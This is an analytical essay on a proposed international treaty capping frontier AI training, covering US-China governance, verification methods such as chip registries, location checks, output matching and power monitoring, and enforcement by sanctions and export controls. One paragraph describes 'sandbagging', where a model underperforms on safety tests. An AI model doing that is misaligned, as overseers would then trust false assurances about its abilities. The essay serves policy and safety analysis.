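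Even a well-chosen training limit may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues designed their limits on the basis that the AI of 2025 could not do much to improve AI. They noted that once models could substantially automate that work, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By December 2026, Microsoft was writing that AI increasingly accelerates AI development. If that is right, people could still use existing models under a ban on new training to search for efficiency gains that would undermine it, and the draft treaty needs stronger controls on how models are used.

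### Dangerous models or dangerous uses

A ban on large training runs stops useful models along with dangerous ones. The successor model in State A might have helped hospitals and grid operators find flaws in their software before criminals did. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean losing such benefits.

Narrow prohibitions would burden states much less because all other AI development could continue. Microsoft proposes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A government that would never agree to halt its AI industry might well agree to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons, since it probably does not want that to happen anyway.

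Bans on particular uses of AI are also well suited to holding states to account. A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons concerns the government's own conduct, and its officials know whether they are keeping it. A promise that no model on its territory will be able to attack power grids is harder to keep, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Finding flaws in grid software also takes much the same skill whether the user means to repair them or exploit them, so a ban on that ability might also ban defenders' tools. A ban that covered only the attack itself would come too late to protect the state attacked.

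The choice between narrow prohibitions and a broad halt depends largely on how bad the worst case is. If the main danger is a series of blackouts and thefts, narrow prohibitions with testing before release are more proportionate, and governments can learn from the failures. If there is a one in ten chance of extinction, as Scher and colleagues say many experts believe, governments cannot rely on learning from failures, and a broad halt becomes much easier to defend. Governments can act before settling that disagreement, because they could agree on forbidden uses now and still limit training later. However, the first agreement might give them an excuse to put off limits on training, which are harder to agree on.

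### Two countries or all of them

MIRI's two versions of a treaty have almost the same rules but would be governed very differently. The If Anyone Builds It draft invites every state to join. Its council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Eight votes would be enough to order a surprise inspection in the United States. The November version starts with a council of only the United States and China, and each can veto any decision.

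The case for starting with the United States and China is practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next might need a couple of years to catch up. Together they could also press most other states to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it would need a separate arrangement.

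But the veto would let China and the United States each block surprise inspections on its own territory, because these need the agreement of the whole council. Both would continue to monitor each other through their intelligence services, and the agency would have to share everything it knew with them. Each could therefore be fairly well informed about the other's cheating but unable to have inspectors confirm it. The two governments could also order inspections of every other member while exempting themselves. A better rule would bar council members from voting on inspections of their own territory, although both governments might refuse to join on those terms.

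Both might also refuse to join on any terms, because a government may think it does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each side. One possible reason, given by one of MIRI's treaty authors in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, is that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owner too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage.

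The case for racing to develop AI depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. As a rough model, suppose a country that races while its rival holds back gains B if all goes well and loses L if its AI causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. Racing is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. If p is 10 per cent, restraint is better whenever the loss would be more than nine times the gain. If p is 1 per cent, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain. Two governments could both reason correctly and still disagree about racing if they estimate the risk differently.

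If its rival is not holding back, a country that stops gives up the prize and still faces the catastrophe that the rival might cause. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks a pact could achieve this without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly address the same worry in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, contending that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their case for cooperation depends on that claim, because a restraint that a rival cannot check gives it no reason to hold back.

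Joining the treaty would improve the legal position of a smaller state like State B, even though MIRI's website draft does not provide for compensation and the November version would let State B request an inspection but not vote on it. If State A allowed the company to exceed the limit, and the resulting model was then used to bring down State B's grid, State A's breach of the treaty would be a wrongful act and State B could claim reparation under the general law. State B would also have a stronger case on causation than it has today, because the treaty would have banned other companies' models above the limit too, making it harder for State A to argue that the attacker would have used one of those instead.

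## How compliance could be checked

Suppose State A joins a treaty like MIRI's and promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Verification is how State B would find out whether State A is keeping that promise. State B would need to know where State A's AI chips are, what they are used for, whether State A tested its models as it claims, and whether it has any undeclared sites.

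Three long reports examine how states could check compliance, each under different assumptions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments strongly want an agreement, but that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to get around it. They want checks that would make a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

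*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can split a training run among small sites with little loss, software will improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

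All three reports are fairly hopeful, but they are not independent. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's.

The table shows how far each method had got by December 2026. The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart, except the one for re-running work, which comes from Harack and colleagues.

| Method | Already built or tested | Still missing | When it could be ready |
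|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site inspections | Inspections of exported chips | A registry of the world's AI chips | Under a year |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Prototypes on a few chips | Chips that can resist tampering by a state | At least two years |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Designs | A device that rival states both trust | One to two years to develop, and another to make and fit |
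| Re-running a sample of declared work | Methods on paper | A data centre that both sides trust | About five years |
| Checking a model's outputs | Tests on small open models | Use on secret frontier models | Now, for open models |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Routine tracking of large sites | A reliable way to find small sites abroad | Now, for large sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Programmes in other industries | Protection from the whistleblower's own government | Soon, but with uncertain results |

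A treaty could also make a violation easier for State B to prove. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state might refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could make this refusal a breach. State B would then have to prove only that State A had kept inspectors out, which is much easier than proving that a secret training run took place.

### Where the chips are

The simplest method is to count the chips. A state declares its data centres and lists each chip's serial number in a registry. Inspectors then compare a random sample with the list, and cameras watch the chips between visits. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time, however large the site. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central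 record of the millions already in use when they wrote.

Sampling works only if inspectors can tell real chips from fake ones. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes from the case that inspectors should read the labels on equipment and also test whether it runs.

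Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks on American chip exports that could start within about a year. They rate site visits as highly effective but too costly to be routine. Live video is cheaper, but AI has made it easier to fake. They also suggest recalling a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips are still in the country. Malaysia might accept this, but China would probably insist on a neutral office.

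Chips can also help to prove their location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip. The landmark times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the area.

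The time a chip takes to reply shows only its maximum distance. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, indirect routes and network congestion also affect the delay, so a slow reply might come from a nearby chip. A treaty would therefore need landmarks close to each declared site, and State A should have to produce a fast enough reply.

Location verification is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips accurately worldwide. Engineers have demonstrated the idea on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops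 location tracking for AI chips* describes a version that Nvidia's customers can choose to install, which a treaty would have to make compulsory. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on rented chips. Using 167 landmarks, the researchers placed an Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. They located a newer B200 to within 44 kilometres. An error of 270 kilometres is small enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not from one in Singapore. The sample of decoys is also small, and a method that missed a fifth of decoys would still reject all 11 about one time in twelve. The test also assumed a cooperative host, which State A might not be.

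The main weakness is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a capable state with physical access to them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but telling apart a million chips of the same model would be much harder.

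### What the chips are doing

Most chips that run a finished model for customers can also train a new one, so State B needs to know how State A uses them. The basic method is a form of accounting:

1. The data centre logs every job and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the log. This prevents anyone from changing the log later, but does not reveal its contents.
2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs at random.
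3. A data centre that both states trust re-runs those jobs, using code and data that State A supplies in confidence.
4. Inspectors check that the results match the log and that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time.

The last step becomes more demanding as sites get larger. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If State A can account for 98 per cent of them, 144,000 chip-hours remain. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, those hours are enough for about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so State A would need almost five months to reach the 10^24 limit unobserved. With 100,000 chips and the same 2 per cent gap, it could reach the limit in about two weeks, so the largest data centres would need almost perfect accounts.

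Nobody has yet built the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order", because each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building. Comparing results is also difficult, since computers can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same job twice.

Monitoring devices could reduce how much work inspectors have to re-run. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of hardware:

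- **Security features inside the chip** can record what it does in the most detail, but a government has to trust the company that made it.
- **Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
- **Sensors** measure things like electricity use, which helps to show whether the declared jobs account for all the activity. They reveal little about what each job was.

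One design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, or control which other chips it can communicate with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and storing fingerprints of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it in a private facility. The aim is to stop the results of a secret job from leaving through those cables.

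A simpler idea is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything else. Such a group could run a model that answers customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and engineers could probably impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment. But it would hinder permitted work that needs many chips at once, such as scientific simulations.

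Researchers disagree about how much inspectors could learn from electricity use alone. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites a finding that the rhythm of a site's power use distinguishes training from running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart think the two would be difficult to tell apart if a state were trying to mislead inspectors. They could both be right, because power use may become a less reliable signal once a state has a reason to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like in that site's power use.

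Much of this work is at an early stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for existing data centres that would protect each side's secrets, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes.

### Whether a model is the one declared

If State A says that its chips are running only an approved model, inspectors can check a sample of the model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of this.

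A language model generates its answer in small pieces called tokens, each usually selected partly at random. The random selections depend on a starting number, or seed. If the inspector runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed, the copy should produce almost the same tokens. Small rounding differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the method measures how far the operator's selections are from the copy's and averages the result over many tokens.

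Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three openly available models, the largest with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used nine setups for each model and collected about a million tokens from each setup. Some setups ran the model honestly on different equipment, while others altered it, such as by compressing it (storing its numbers less precisely) to save money. When the model was run honestly, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, the method detected the crudest compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

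The method worked less well when the honest setups used a mixture of chips. In that case, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness for the largest model. Performance recovered when the inspector used the same equipment as the operator. One honest setup, which used different software, differed so much from the rest that the main comparison excluded it. A treaty might therefore have to specify which software operators may use.

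A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is also high for a dispute between governments. An agency that made 1,000 checks a month on honest operators would get about ten false alarms a month. It could clear most of them by repeating the check, but not those caused by a difference in equipment, because the same difference would affect the repeat.

The biggest limitation for a treaty is that the inspector needs a copy of the model. This is easy with open models, but State A's best model may be among its most valuable secrets. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but such proofs are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic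 Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much faster but somewhat less certain method, in which the operator commits to the whole calculation and then reveals only a few randomly chosen parts.

Safety tests raise a similar problem, because State A could test a harmless model and then release a different one. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer where only code that both sides have approved can run. The environment would record a fingerprint of the model so that inspectors could later check that the released model had the same one. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this environment, but it may not be secure against a determined government.

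These methods can confirm that State A ran a particular test on a particular model, but not that the test was reliable. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", when a model performs below its real ability in a test, as an unsolved problem. If a dangerous model did this, State A might honestly report a reassuring result.

### Sites that nobody declared

All the methods so far depend on knowing which chips to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals and concludes that, as treaties try to control smaller amounts of compute, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, though inspectors can still monitor known chips one by one.

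A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed at a common level of precision. Together, the chips would perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds.

Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt, and that cooling adds roughly 60 per cent. The site would therefore need between one and two megawatts. In early November 2026, the largest operating AI data centre tracked in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, listed at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, at about 946. The hidden site would need about a thousandth as much power as either. The next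 table compares sites of different sizes at the same speed per chip.

| Site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 5 years | 26 kilowatts |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 16 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, equal to 1,475,000 H100s | 28 minutes | More than 1,246 megawatts |

These times are conservative estimates. MIRI's treaty drafters expect 16 chips to reach the limit in about two years, which implies a speed two and a half times as high. At that speed, the 1,000 chips would take only 12 days.

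Satellite images are good for finding large sites. They show the buildings, construction work and rooftop cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much power the computers use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, so it would probably miss the site with 1,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggest that searches for secret data centres may work above 50,000 chips, so they would rely mainly on tracking the chips.

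Even for large sites, overhead images give a better estimate of power than of computing capacity. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000, but hardly changed the estimate of its power. Three weeks later, Epoch AI raised its power estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. Such estimates are respectable given that they are made without anyone's permission, and they are useful because companies' announcements are not always accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between what companies had announced and what was visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. But estimates from images are too rough to show whether State A has kept to a precise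 limit.

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that even 16 chips would use as much power as about 20 American homes, day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when closed. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six used power as steadily. If that sample is typical, American inspectors would have to visit nearly 4,000 buildings where no violation had occurred. The estimate is fewer than ten when based on a model designed to represent the whole country.

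Utilities already look for unexplained electricity use. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used about as much as 16 AI chips. The utility eventually cut the theft by over 80 per cent by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded. An AI site without its own meter would be harder to find. Parshall expects that searching for such sites across the United States would in many cases take about as many inspections as the government's workplace safety agency makes now, roughly 30,000 a year. These estimates leave out sites that generate their own electricity.

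A government can realistically use electricity data to look for lawbreakers on its own territory. But when State B checks on State A, State A controls the data and could alter them. State B would need direct access to the meters, or its own meters at important points in State A's grid. Few governments would allow that, because the same data could help an enemy choose targets.

Violations are much easier to detect if the treaty sets a higher limit. Parshall finds that a run of 10^27 FLOP, spread over two years, would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide it. The company in State A that planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need about five months with 10,000 chips, at a site large enough for satellites to find. With 1,000 chips it would need four years. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop more dangerous projects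 than a limit of 10^27, but State B would find it much harder to tell whether State A was complying.

### Chips that are already missing

Smuggling figures give some idea of how many chips a registry might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. That would be about a third of China's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

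Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One started with the missing chips described in indictments and press reports, which together equalled almost 300,000 H100s, and assumed that investigators discover about a quarter of the smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales. The central estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000. These are encouragingly close, although the evidence for both may include some of the same chips. Two earlier estimates, one for 2024 alone and one up to the end of 2025, were somewhat lower.

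Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Innocent causes, such as differences in how each country records goods in transit, could explain some of the $3.2 billion gap, but probably not all of it.

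Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips is enough for 290 sites like the one with 1,000 chips. These figures do not show that a treaty would fail, because selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China and the Chinese government has little reason to help enforce American export controls. If China joined a treaty, it would have to declare the chips, and it probably knows where many of them are. The United States would still have trouble confirming that the declaration was complete.

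Many chips outside China also have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to particular companies, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a more thorough search would locate more. But even a registry that covered 99.9 per cent of the chips would miss about 20,000.

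### People who know

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with employees and spying by national intelligence agencies as three of their six layers of verification. All three could be in use sooner than most of the hardware, and they might reveal a site that satellites and meters would miss.

A project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each of 200 employees had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one report. With ten employees, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Whistleblowing is therefore least likely to expose small sites, which are also the hardest to detect in other ways. Each employee's real chance of reporting could be much lower than 1 per cent, because employees may believe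 in the project or fear prison.

National laws that protect whistleblowers usually assume that the employer is the wrongdoer and the government will help. Under a treaty, the government itself might be the wrongdoer. An engineer in State A would need a way to contact the international agency without State A finding out, and would probably need to live in another country afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose keeping such reports out of public view and limiting them to narrowly defined matters, so that the programme does not become a channel for other state or company secrets. Inspectors could also interview engineers, who would then not have to come forward themselves, but State A could choose or coach the interviewees.

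### Secrets, tampering and military devices

A government that lets inspectors into its data centres may also let in spies. The code and the trained model might be worth billions of dollars, and knowledge of how an army uses AI could be even more valuable during a war. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study.

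Engineers can partly solve this problem. Fingerprints of the logs let State A commit to a record without showing it, and a sealed test can return only a pass or fail. But both sides must then trust the checking device, and each may suspect the other of hiding something in it. Baker and colleagues call for hardware designs to be published so that experts on both sides can examine them. They also warn that verification could concentrate information and power among a few parties, so they would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any action the system takes against a chip.

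A state that owns the building and the chips has years to look for weaknesses in the monitors. Baker and colleagues accept that such a state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a crude but dependable alternative. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator switches them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. State A would lose the use of its chips, which gives it a good reason to help develop better monitors.

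Military devices are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues describe verification of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. A drone moves around, works without a connection to any data centre and may contain some of an army's most sensitive software. Even if State A let State B inspect one, State B would not know whether it still ran the same program a week later. A treaty might be able to cover the data centres where an army trains its models, but it is much harder to see how inspectors could check what those models do in the field.

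Better software also makes every method less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's treaty drafters assume, a model that now needs 1,000 chips for 29 days would need 37 chips for the same period in three years. Those chips would use about as much electricity as 50 American homes. Finding them in another country would be close to impossible without an informant, so verification would depend mostly on having tracked the chips since they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could work for new chips, because so few companies can make them. Governments would have to find the older chips when the treaty began, and there will be more of these the longer governments wait to start a registry.

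## What could be done to a state that breaks the rules

Suppose inspectors find that State A let the company train its new model past a treaty's limit. State A will have weighed what it stood to gain against the chance of being caught and what State B and the other members could then do to it.

### When cheating pays

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s. As *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) recounts, Dresher and Kuhn introduced inspection games with Cold War arms control in mind. In a very simple version, a state that cheats gains G if nobody notices. Inspectors notice with probability p, and then the state loses the gain and suffers a penalty P. On average, cheating pays if:

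(1 − p) × G > p × P

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed the gain if inspectors catch half of all violations (p = 0.5), and nine times the gain if they catch one in ten (p = 0.1). For a secret training run worth $10 billion to State A, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion in the first case and $90 billion in the second. Few penalties on a large state come near $90 billion, so better detection will usually deter cheating more than a harsher threat.

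A state can also time its violations to avoid inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's inspection game, in which the inspector has to spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period and the other side can count them. Once inspectors have made their last visit of the year, the chance that an inspection will catch a violation is zero until January. An agency with a quota should therefore hold some visits back.

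The model fails if cheating brings a lasting strategic lead. Penalties come after the violation, and by then State A might have AI that lets it ignore sanctions or threaten anyone who proposes them. P would then be close to zero even if detection were certain. Detecting the violation too late would also bring P close to zero.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, the other resumes too, and both are back in a race. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average.

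That is encouragingly low, but detection only counts if it comes in time. At the start of Gan's pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. The same inspections would then have about a 17 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time, down from 32 per cent at the start, and the penalty would have to be five times the gain from cheating instead of about twice. More inspections could compensate, but in Gan's main example they would cost more than the agreement is worth after month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it would mean the two countries never signed.

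Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so those dates should not be used for planning. The general point holds for any pause that lets computing capacity grow, and it is a good reason to limit new chips as well as training. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet, but it is a low standard for a dangerous technology, because a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

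The possible consequences differ in who can use them and against whom.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | On whom it works | Cost to the imposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | Any state with evidence | Governments that need others' goodwill | Exposed intelligence sources |
| Countermeasures | Injured states | States that depend on them for something | Retaliation, and liability if they are wrong |
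| Sanctions | Large economies | Smaller states that rely on trade | Lost trade and retaliation |
| Loss of chips or market access | Chip-producing countries and large markets | Countries and firms without alternatives | Lost sales and new competitors |
| Security Council action | Nine of 15 members, if no permanent member objects | States that no permanent member protects | Concessions to win votes |
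| Automatic treaty penalties | The treaty's members or its agency | Members | Exposure to the same penalty |
| Sabotage | Major military and cyber powers | Projects at a few large sites | A risk of war |

### What an injured state can do by itself

State B could first publicly name State A as responsible. Factual attribution of this kind has few drawbacks, though convincing evidence may reveal how State B's spies obtained it. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya, malicious software that had spread from Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage. Russia denied it and paid nothing. Naming State A is still worthwhile because allies are unlikely to join in stronger measures without it.

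Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects damage to reputation to be the main deterrent against great powers breaking an AI agreement. A bad reputation harms a country as long as it needs trading partners. Finke is unsure that countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with those without it. If they gained little, the deterrent would weaken just when the technology became most dangerous.

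Countermeasures go further. State B could suspend an aviation agreement with State A, for example, or withhold payments it owes under a treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set several limits:

- State B may act only against the state responsible, and only to make it comply. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
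- State B must first ask State A to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
- It may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights.

State B also acts at its own risk, because its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act if it has misread the evidence and State A broke no rule. This danger is serious with AI incidents, where a government may have to respond before it knows whether it has seen an attack or a malfunction.

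These limits leave some room for pressure. In 1978, France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that this response was not clearly disproportionate. But the United States could put pressure on France because France wanted those flights. If State B is a small country, State A may hardly notice what State B suspends.

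An injured state's allies could help it respond, though governments disagree about whether states that have not been injured themselves may take countermeasures on its behalf. In 2019 Estonia argued that they may do so in response to cyber operations, and France argued that they may not. A treaty limiting AI training would largely avoid this problem. The International Law Commission's commentary treats every party to a disarmament treaty as injured by a breach, because each party's restraint depends on the others'. By the same reasoning, every party to the AI treaty could respond to a state that broke it.

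### Sanctions and the Security Council

Sanctions are the usual next step in proposed treaties, including MIRI's. Many are lawful even if the target hasn't broken any rule, because a state can generally choose whom it trades with unless it has promised otherwise. The United States has already imposed sanctions on organisations behind AI-generated disinformation.

Sanctions have a mixed record against governments. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 40 of 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five as successes. Both counts probably understate the effect of sanctions, because a threat that works immediately may never be recorded as a case. But sanctions seem poorly suited to stopping a violation that promises a decisive military lead, since governments have endured years of hardship for much less.

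Large economies can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Within weeks China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

The UN Security Council could make sanctions binding on every country, or authorise force, if it found a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A member must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute it is party to, but it can vote on sanctions or force against itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore each block any such measure against themselves or a country they protect.

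The United States used its veto in this way in October 1986, after losing the Nicaragua case. Eleven members of the Council supported a resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment and three abstained, but the American veto defeated it. Since 2022 a veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly. The debate embarrasses the country that cast the veto, but the Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions. The Council is more useful against a state without a powerful ally. If State A had no such ally, and both Washington and Beijing feared its project, the Council could act quickly.

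### Export controls

Governments already make heavy use of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules considerably in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department's new rule targets data centres in third countries. Chinese developers had been able to rent American chips there without importing any.

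Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November. A data centre now needs a licence to use controlled chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, except to qualifying American-owned customers. Four days later, the US Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

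How much difference this makes depends on enforcement and on China's own chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the installed computing capacity of the United States with the total available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
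| China may rent American chips through large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement, with no more licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Strict controls could also backfire. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to restrict access to advanced computing somewhat and to speed up the switch to domestic chips. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting that view, but former Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has made much the same argument from a chip seller's perspective.

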